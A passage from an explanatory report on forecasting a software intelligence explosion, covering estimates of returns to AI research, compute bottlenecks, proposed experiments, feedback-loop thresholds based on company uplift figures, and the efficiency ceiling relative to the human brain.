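The human side of the study is more relevant to r. METR found that the effort behind each successful contribution, and the average speed-up from it, had both stayed roughly constant since January 2025. If each 1% improvement always takes the same effort, ideas aren't getting harder to find, so β is close to zero and r is much higher than any historical estimate. METR found this surprising, and it would be a mistake to rely on it, because counting successful contributions leaves out failed attempts, and counting the hours spent on a contribution leaves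 out the outside research it drew on.

### Experiments on research budgets

None of these results measure how well research labour can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question, and suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to randomize both labour and compute across teams. Because this is expensive, they also suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI labour in place of human labour or asking research managers what they would expect to happen.

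| Experiment | What it would inform | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random compute budgets, same staff | Compute's weight in research | Teams can copy each other's ideas |
| Random labour and compute | σ and λ | Cost |
| Different numbers of AI agents | σ over a wide range, limits on parallel work | Agents run out of improvements within their reach |
| Small-scale discoveries retested in large training runs | Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models | Needs near-frontier compute |
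| Old and new training data, same algorithms | How much of the growth in efficiency came from data | Results depend on the test used |
| Survey of research managers | Compute's weight, λ, extreme values of σ | Answers are guesses |

In the survey, managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The last estimate gives λ directly, because doubling both inputs multiplies progress by 2^λ. The other two give the weights.

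Together, the answers could in principle also give a rough estimate of σ. Suppose λ is 1 and the weights are equal. Doubling the researchers alone would raise progress by 47% if σ is 2.6 and not at all if σ is zero. These values are roughly the two conflicting estimates from company records, and a manager might be able to tell the two cases apart. But no guess is precise enough to distinguish a ρ of −0.2 from one of +0.2, because doubling the researchers has almost the same effect in both cases.

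Real trials would need larger changes to distinguish those two values. A company can't give a team a thousand times more researchers, but it can take away most of the team's compute, which also makes labour abundant relative to compute, as a takeoff would. With equal weights, a hundredfold cut in compute would reduce the effective research input to 6% of its original level if ρ is −0.2 and to 17% if ρ is +0.2. Doubling labour would produce a far smaller difference. But a team with very little compute may have to switch to different problems, and progress on those may not be comparable.

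AI labour would allow an even wider range, because an experimenter can run one agent or ten thousand. Trammell proposes an experiment of this kind, in which larger and larger groups of agents are given the same problem. But the agents might exhaust the improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model, and adding more agents would then achieve little even with plenty of compute. An experimenter who attributed this to a shortage of compute would underestimate σ. To avoid this mistake, they could give the agents more compute once progress had levelled off, and rule out a shortage if progress didn't resume.

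The other uncertainty about compute is whether researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than the largest training runs, and tests of transfer have so far given mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so researchers with little compute could easily discard it. But contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun developed the Muon optimizer, which cut their training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these extrapolations.

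One success doesn't show how often small experiments mislead. A better test would take all the promising discoveries from small-scale research in some period, including those that nobody adopted, and try them at several larger scales. The share that still worked at each scale would show how quickly small experiments become less reliable as scale increases. A similar test on innovations that failed at small scale would show how many good ideas researchers miss.

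Experiments on data would change estimates of r more than estimates of σ. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most software progress came from better data. Current methods can't separate the effects of data and algorithms well, because developers changed both at the same time. Training old and new algorithms on the same data would help separate them, although a dataset can look better merely because it resembles the test.

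### What short trials can measure

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that some of these experiments may be impractical. Testing whether a new algorithm works at the frontier requires paying for a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. METR expects other kinds of research to be cheaper to check, including improvements to post-training and to how efficiently models run. Trials will probably concentrate on those areas and on problems with a clear score, like NanoGPT. Much of AI research has no such score, and researchers also have to choose what to work on.

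A short trial can measure λ, which data from balanced growth can't, but it contains almost no information about β. If a team improves efficiency by a few per cent in six weeks, ideas will hardly get harder to find in that time. However, β can be calculated by combining λ from a trial with r from historical data. Suppose a trial found that doubling both labour and compute made progress 1.6 times as fast. Then λ would be about 0.68. If historical data put r at 1.39, β would be about 0.49. Given the starting rate used earlier, progress would then become ten times as fast about 31 months after full automation, instead of the 15 months that Chan and colleagues' exponents imply.

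But a trial that doubles one team may overestimate λ for a whole field, because a small team can avoid duplicating its own work more easily than thousands of researchers can. The trial would also measure λ near today's number of researchers, and in a takeoff the number would soon leave that range.

One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article doubts that such experiments are the right approach. The commenter finds it hard to imagine what useful data they would add to existing machine learning research, and would rather study the real tasks that AI would have to automate before an explosion could happen. That would mean identifying what prevents AI from doing those tasks, such as needing too many examples, generalizing poorly or not learning on the job, and tracking how quickly these limitations are shrinking.

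Research on barriers to automation is a good way to investigate when full automation will arrive and whether some tasks will delay it for years. Chan and colleagues say that researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Such research would not show how fast progress would be after full automation, since the same barriers could fall on the same date in two worlds with different values of r and σ. But it could make the budget experiments more useful, because an experimenter who knows which improvements agents can't find, and why, has a better chance of telling a shortage of compute from a shortage of ability.

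## Measurements of how much AI already contributes to AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so a weak feedback loop already exists. Researchers can try to measure its strength before full automation. Older trends and company accounts provide little evidence of that strength, because people did almost all the research in the years they cover.

AI companies hold most of the necessary data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. It adds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

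### A threshold for the loop

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless made a rough calculation in September 2026. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

- The return to research is r, which they estimate from growth rates, as in the historical studies.
- The second factor is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
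- The third is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1% and training compute stays the same.

If the product is above 1, each gain in efficiency adds more research effort than researchers need to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Because the index behaves like a logarithm, they define capability as e raised to the power of the score. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, which makes the third factor 6.5. This value assumes that better software raises capability in the same way as more compute. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency, research staff and compute have all roughly tripled each year.

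The remaining factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has published a measurement of that kind, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. It wasn't clear then that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a productivity uplift of about 4x. Spread over 16 points, this is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product of the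 three factors is 0.56, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

The table shows the same calculation with other uplifts, keeping the 16 points, the 6.5 and the yearly tripling of research effort. The two lowest uplifts are from a survey of technical workers that METR published in May 2026. The highest is the increase in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

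| Uplift over 16 points | Rise per point | Product if software improves 3x a year | Product if software improves 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (METR survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2x (METR survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8x (code merged) | 13% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

If software progress is 3x a year, AI would need to have multiplied research effort nearly twelvefold for the loop to be strong enough. The eightfold increase in code would be too small even if it meant an eightfold increase in research, which it almost certainly doesn't. If progress is 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold uplift is then enough, but METR's figures are still too low.

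The 10x figure fits badly with the other inputs, which weakens the case for the reversal. If the third factor is 6.5, software progress of 10x a year would add 15 points a year to the index. Training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year, would add another 9 or 10, for a total of about 25. But Claude gained its 16 points over 12 to 17 months, or 11–16 points a year. So either software progress was slower than 10x a year or each improvement was worth fewer points. If we keep the 10x and reduce the 6.5 until the total matches Claude's actual gain, the threshold rises to 11–17%, and the observed 9% is again too low. This argument would fail if Anthropic's training compute grew much more slowly than the industry's.

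The threshold also depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort grew 2.1x a year instead of 3x, and software improved 3x a year, the threshold would be about 10%, only slightly above the observed figure.

A more serious problem is that the survey covered people's work, while research effort also includes experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on research as a whole should be smaller than the uplift on human tasks. If σ is 1 and compute's share is two thirds, as the company accounts suggest, a fourfold increase in labour raises total research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The product then falls to 0.19 for 3x software progress and to 0.39 for 10x.

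The fourfold estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think so, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. VibeCodeHQ, a website about coding tools, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff with a median of about four times as much output. This may be the survey that produced the fourfold estimate. Staff may be estimating how long the same tasks would take them without AI, even though they would never have attempted some of those tasks without it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog makes this objection to measures of both work acceleration and the share of work done by AI, since having AI changes what work a company does.

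The index may also be the wrong measure of capability. The loop depends on how good AI is at AI research, while the benchmarks cover many other abilities. If models improved mainly at AI research, the index could rise only a little while research effort rose a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI can easily check its own results when it optimises an algorithm.

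The calculation also leaves out a second feedback loop. Software research can reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, so the same chips supply more AI labour even if no system becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total above the threshold when the first loop alone falls short. They think the second loop is currently weak, given how soon the performance of METR's agents levelled off on NanoGPT.

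Even a product above 1 would not necessarily mean a fast takeoff. If λ is at most 1, a return to research of 2.1 means that β is at most 0.48. If the product also stayed at the table's 1.18, progress would take at least four and a half years to become ten times as fast. An explosion within a year or two would require the loop to keep getting stronger after it crossed the threshold.

### Indicators from AI companies

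Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

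According to Tadepalli, Anthropic built the index by dividing its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: the industry has no standard method, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

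The index does not measure uplift. If the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up work at AL3, or lower, because supervision takes time. The index can also exaggerate changes. If AI already does most of a task and a small improvement moves the task from AL3 to AL4, the index counts the whole task, even though researchers save only a little more time.

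Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a more direct estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company says that AI makes its research significantly faster, but does not yet believe that the research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with the fourfold uplift because the survey was about the output of individual employees, while the risk report is about the pace of research as a whole.

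Both figures could be true if additional labour has a limited effect on progress. When σ is 1, multiplying labour by four multiplies the speed of progress by 4^(a·λ), where a is labour's weight. This speed-up is less than twofold only if a·λ is below 0.5. Taken literally, the two figures would therefore limit a·λ to less than 0.5, and a software intelligence explosion with fixed chips requires a·λ to exceed β. But if the true uplift is only twofold, the limit rises to 1 and rules out very little.

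Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while a frontier company employs thousands of researchers. If each agent could replace a researcher, they should have accelerated research far more than Anthropic reports, unless compute or coordination was already a severe bottleneck. A simpler explanation for the smaller speedup is that today's agents can replace researchers on only some tasks. Either way, the number of agents is a poor estimate of the research labour they supply.

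When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large the share was. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

The level matters because it can be used to estimate the loop without asking staff about their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues model the supply of AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability, K is the compute used to run AI researchers and γ measures how well capability can replace compute. If companies minimise costs, a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by γ% times K's share of research spending. Research from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15–0.3, though Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate out of date.

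If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point on the index would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. Reaching 15% would require just over half the budget, even with the higher γ, and reaching the 9% based on the staff survey would require 29–58%. If the true share is much smaller, either the survey-based estimate is too high or the company has not yet adjusted its spending to what AI can do. The latter is plausible, given how quickly OpenAI's spending changed.

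This growth also makes r harder to estimate. Suppose running AI researchers averaged 5% of OpenAI's research spending during those six months. Even this small share would raise the annual growth rate of research effort by roughly 40%, and the threshold from 15% to about 21% per point. But if spending on one input grows 100-fold in half a year, growth is no longer balanced, and the effect of that spending on software efficiency may not be visible yet. Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore does not give r.

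### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argued in September 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak for an intelligence explosion. If he means the same ratio as Cunningham and colleagues, the product would be 0.1 to 0.2. This is lower than their 0.56, but close to what their formula gives with the low end of METR's survey, or with the fourfold uplift and a compute weight of two thirds. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had similarly concluded in May that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

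The best answer to Naam is that the calculation averages over 16 points, while the loop depends on what the next point adds. Suppose AI had multiplied research effort by 1.2 after the first eight points and by 4 after all 16. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last eight points would have added 15% each, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

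The rise in Anthropic's index from below 1% to 26% in six months offers some support for this. They also cite a measure of research decisions, on which Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues say gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they seem to base this on the same calculation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

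None of this shows that the response has reached 15%. If the uplift is only twofold, and all but 10% of it came in the last eight points, the recent response would be about 7% per point. Naam could be right about the present even if the loop becomes strong enough within a few years. To find out, a company would have to measure uplift in the same way for several successive models, preferably in a trial that randomly assigns staff to older or newer models.

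### How human tasks hold back the loop

The loop could also become much stronger without any change in r, because people still do part of the research. In the standard equation, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to research effort after full automation. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it currently adds 0.56%. The product is therefore 0.56 times r today and would equal r at full automation. If r is 1.5, the product would rise from 0.84 today to 1.5 at full automation, and the loop would eventually explode. If r is 0.9, the loop would never explode, however much of the research AI took over.

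Tadepalli's model shows how the remaining human tasks weaken the loop. Research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. If companies had unlimited AI labour but no additional staff, they could multiply research effort by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − s))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. (This is separate from σ, which is about labour and experimental compute.) Tadepalli uses 0.61 for s, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He took the central value from *GATE*, because nobody has estimated s for AI research.

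| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if s = 0 | Maximum if s = 0.61 | Maximum if s = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4x | 2.2x | 5.9x |
| 50% | 2x | 5.9x | 59x |
| 90% | 10x | 370x | 760,000x |
| 100% | none | none | none |

If we treat the work that Claude leads as work AI can do, Anthropic is in the first row. With s at 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would little more than double its research effort, which fits the company's statement that its research is not yet twice as fast. This match is only weak evidence for the model, because a higher s with limited AI labour could produce the same result.

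We can learn very little from data from this stage about how a larger supply of AI labour would affect research later. With 26% of tasks automated and s at 0.61, increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to a hundred times raises research effort by about 5%. With every task automated, the same increase would raise it about tenfold. Two forecasters who disagree strongly about how fast AI labour will become cheaper would therefore expect almost the same uplift today.

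Tadepalli's returns on efficiency and on capability both have to be above 1, because progress on one can't replace progress on the other. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that humans still do hold research back. If only capability improves quickly, companies spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. He estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45–2.52) by dividing the yearly growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. Half of the weight in the 0.92 figure goes to the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science benchmark.

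This estimate could easily be below 1. If research input includes experimental compute and grows at 1.15 a year, the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24%.

His estimate of the capability returns is higher, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60–8.22. He had no record of which research tasks AI can do, so he used METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He inferred from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and he attributed 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software.

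Anthropic's index suggests much slower automation. At Tadepalli's rate, the share of work that only people can do should have fallen by about 72% between February and August 2026, but the share that Claude did not lead fell by only about 25%. Using the slower rate and leaving his other inputs unchanged reduces the capability returns to about 0.8, which is also too low for an explosion.

This comparison covers only six months at one company, and Claude may be able to do tasks that it doesn't lead. Tadepalli's method is also meant for tasks longer than four hours, and automation may have started slowly because AI had to learn to do shorter ones first. But METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so the time horizon could well overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

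Tadepalli says his model is unsuited to full automation because it always leaves some tasks to humans. If AI took over those tasks too, the condition on capability would no longer matter, and the outcome would depend on the efficiency returns and on experimental compute, which his model leaves out. The change need not be sudden. The table shows that the limit on research effort rises steeply while people still do a tenth of the tasks. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticises the report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

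Measurements from partial automation can also make the loop look too strong. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI improves only some of the algorithms involved. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold, but improving that process further can never raise the total gain above twofold. Someone who measured the loop during the first improvement would expect progress to continue, but it would soon stall unless AI also began to improve the other process.

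The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that as Claude wrote more of the code at Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck. If AI takes over review too, experimental compute could become the next bottleneck, and uplift figures from the years when people were the constraint would give little indication of how severe it is.

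## Reference points for the efficiency ceiling

Measurements inside AI companies might show that a takeoff is speeding up, but not where it will stop. Growth well below the ceiling can look the same whatever the ceiling's height, so forecasters have to estimate that height from other evidence. They usually start with the human brain and ask how much more efficiently than the brain software could learn.

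In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the level at full automation, and treat every value in that range as equally likely. They define full automation as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

### What the ceiling decides

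Effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Each factor of ten therefore equals a year of progress at the recent pace, and the two ends of the range correspond to 6 and 16 more years. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and that full automation would make software progress about eight times as fast. Software alone would then produce four years of progress per year. If that pace stayed constant, software would reach the lower ceiling after 18 months and the higher one after four years.

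The pace would not stay constant, though. In their model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. Their central value for p is 0.3. Their r already allows for a fixed supply of experimental compute, so the threshold for acceleration is 1. They subtract the same amount from r at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance. If it starts at 3.6, the top of their range, it falls to 1 after 72%.

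The table applies a simplified version of this model, with p at 0.3 and a starting pace of four factors of ten a year.

| r at full automation | Ceiling (factors of ten) | Acceleration ends after | Top speed relative to the start | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.1x | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2.7 | 1.2x | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.9x | 5.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.0 | 5.4x | 11.5 |
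| 3.6 | 6 | 4.3 | 4.6x | 6.0 |
| 3.6 | 16 | 11.6 | 57x | 15.8 |

With r at 1.2, the ceiling makes little difference in the first year, because most of the speed comes from the initial jump. It matters more by the end of the second year, when software would have delivered 4.7 years of progress under the lower ceiling and 7.6 under the higher one. With r at 3.6, the ceiling almost entirely determines how much progress software delivers, since software comes close to it within a year in both cases. The last row is hard to believe, because efficiency would rise tenfold every day and a half at the peak rate.

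The steady decline in r is itself a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r stayed at 1.2 until just below the ceiling, the first year would bring 5.4 years of progress whichever ceiling was right.

The ceiling also affects their estimate of r. Before accounting for it, they estimated r at 1.7, based on past research and several other adjustments. They then assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from the ceiling and would gain three by 2030. If r drops by 0.17 with each order of magnitude, it falls to 1.2. The same method gives about 1.4 if the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude away and 0.85 if it is 6. Their central estimate is therefore above 1 partly because of where they put the ceiling.

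Even the lower ceiling would leave room for a dramatic takeoff. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who guesses that six factors of ten could mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden also roughly estimate that six years of progress would be enough to reach what the AI Futures Project calls a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over a company's best human researcher would be twice that person's lead over the median researcher there.

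### From the brain to the range

Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, would therefore take a human expert about 10^24 operations. They suppose that training the first AI capable of full automation would take 10^28 operations, and that the trained system would do as much research per operation as a human expert. Its training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

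They then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than the brain.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data relative to the size of the network | 10–100,000x |
| Spending all of the training on relevant material | 3–10x |
| Better data, such as excellent explanations and superhuman examples | 3–300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100x |
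| Combining the differences that make some people more able than others | 3–10x |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30x |
| Better coordination, with copies sharing their internal states directly | 3–10x |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals between distant regions and learning rules that can use only information from nearby synapses. Davidson and Houlden note that AI hardware has its own constraints, and that evolution could develop the brain's hardware and software together, which researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

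The low estimates multiply to about 4 factors of ten and the high estimates to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 gives the range of 6 to 16.

This range is lower than the individual gains suggest. If the gains were independent and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the ceiling would most likely be about 13 factors of ten above full automation, with a 90% range of roughly 10 to 16. A ceiling of 6 factors of ten would require every gain to be at its minimum. Low values are still worth taking seriously because the gains overlap, and the same people guessed most of them, so they could all be too high. The list also includes no gain smaller than threefold, although some of these improvements might turn out to be worth nothing.

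### Computation in the brain

The comparison with human learning depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody has measured directly. If the brain did 10^17 operations a second instead of 10^15, human learning would take 10^26 operations, and the gap between AI training and human learning would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. The trained AI might also do more or less research per operation than a person. The comparison also counts only one lifetime of learning and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain beforehand.

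The size of the gap also depends on the training run that first produces full automation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes a run of 10^29 operations, which makes the gap five factors of ten. It then adds the same 4 to 10 for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. This provides little independent support for Davidson and Houlden's estimate because it reuses the most uncertain part of it.

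A company would know how much compute it had used to train its first fully automated researcher. That would remove one source of uncertainty about the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning, but it would barely help the company estimate how much more efficient than the brain software could become.

### Data and human learning

The largest item on the list comes from the Chinchilla study, which recommends about 20 data points of training data for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Davidson and Houlden count the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point a second, or 10^9 in 30 years. That is far too little data for the brain's size by the Chinchilla standard. They calculate that a better balance between data and parameters would give the same performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute.

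If we take this literally and reduce the product of parameters and data by 4.5 orders of magnitude while keeping the Chinchilla ratio, we get a model with about 400 million parameters, smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. It is hard to believe that such a model could match a human brain. One second of human experience may contain far more information than one token of text, and a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance of parameters and data for the brain might be completely different, which is why their estimate for this item starts at only tenfold.

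AI can learn less efficiently than people do if it can get more data. A model trained with the compute of a human lifetime at the Chinchilla ratio would need about 1.4 trillion data points, or 45,000 years of experience at one data point per second. Ordinary text is plentiful, but there is much less data on things such as how a good research project develops over a year. Where data are scarce, AI would have to use them about as efficiently as a person does, or produce more.

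In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that much recent progress came from using up text that already existed on the internet. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He added that internet text is poorly suited to teaching AI many real-world tasks, so automated researchers might do much better by designing training material for the skills that most need improvement.

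### Efficiency and capability

A ceiling on efficiency could mean a limit on how far developers can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, or on how capable they can make a model with a given amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden mean the second. They think there may be much less room to reduce compute, because no algorithm could train a human-level system with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce about one word.

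Yet their main historical reason for doubting a high ceiling comes from studies that held capability constant. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and it did not confidently identify any much larger gains. When a commenter pointed out the mismatch, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high ceiling.

He also suggested a more relevant test, in which researchers would train the best possible model today with the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then estimate how much compute the methods of that time would have needed to match it. They could do this long before full automation. The test would measure how far capability has risen at fixed compute, but not how much further it could rise. The estimate would also require extrapolating the performance of the old methods to larger scales.

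Knowing the exact efficiency ceiling, in factors of ten, would still not settle how much better AI would become at research. Davidson's central assumptions imply that ten times more effective training compute makes researchers progress four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave him 2.2 times. These rates compound to about 4,100-fold and 110-fold over six factors of ten, and to about 4 billion-fold and 300,000-fold over sixteen.

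The AI Futures Project avoids this conversion by modelling research taste directly, and its model ends with AI levelling off at the limits of intelligence. It grants that forecasts based on the brain's computation have a surprisingly good record of predicting when AI would reach human level, but now considers benchmark trends better evidence for that. Neither helps much with estimating the ceiling, because the forecasts' record concerns AI catching up with the brain, not surpassing it, and benchmark trends are more data on growth.

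### Estimates without an upper limit

The estimates become less reliable the further they go beyond the brain's efficiency. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why the estimated gain from better learning algorithms was 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson replied that this item covered all other possible improvements and was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and had others review the results. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

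He thought the estimate did contain some evidence. Many technologies have never gained ten factors of ten in efficiency, and he thought r could easily fall below 1 along the way. The list also made him take larger explosions more seriously, because he found several significant improvements on the brain when he might have found none. These are reasons to doubt very low and very high ceilings, but they can't distinguish 10 from 16.

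Another commenter noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so very large gains have a precedent. Davidson answered that transistors started far behind what evolution had produced. When he reran the model allowing efficiency up to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain's, instead of 10, the chance of more than three years of progress within a year barely changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress rose from about 15% to about 25%.

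Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. From this, Forethought calculates that conventional chips could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. No known law sets a similar minimum for the computation that learning requires, so the limit on software efficiency is less certain. Because chips are still far from their limit, a takeoff that had exhausted software improvements could continue if AI designed better hardware.

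### Limits of individual components

Some parts of AI software have known limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels use 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double their speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and might continue to. Adding up the limits of all the components would estimate the ceiling more directly than comparing AI with the brain.

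The known limits account for very little of the range. A doubling is 0.3 factors of ten, which is 5% of a ceiling of 6 factors of ten and 2% of a ceiling of 16. Nearly all the rest would have to come from better architectures, learning algorithms and data, and nobody has a comparable limit for those.

Known limits are more useful for interpreting progress toward the ceiling. Suppose AI doubles kernel speed in two months, bringing kernels to their limit. Extrapolating that rate would give a 64-fold efficiency gain in a year, but kernels could not get any faster. Such limits, along with bottlenecks in processes that AI has not improved, cause the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

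Returns to research might therefore rise and fall as AI exhausts some components and learns to improve others, rather than decline steadily as Davidson and Houlden assume. An estimate of r made during a temporary dip could be too low. To tell whether returns are dipping temporarily or falling because the overall ceiling is near, a company would need to track each component separately, including how much compute it uses and how close it is to any known limit.

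## Expert judgement and Bayesian updating

The existing evidence allows a wide range of values for r and the compute bottleneck, and an even wider range for the efficiency ceiling, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement. They usually give each unknown number a probability distribution, based on how likely they think each value is. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the resulting takeoff, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the simulated takeoffs last less than a year, the forecast is a 30% chance of a takeoff that fast.

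Forecasters can then revise the distributions as evidence arrives. When there are two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A result that is three times as likely under the first hypothesis triples the odds of the first against the second. Even a striking result leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely under both. The builders of the two takeoff models discussed below mostly adjust their ranges by hand instead of applying the rule formally.

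### Simulated takeoffs

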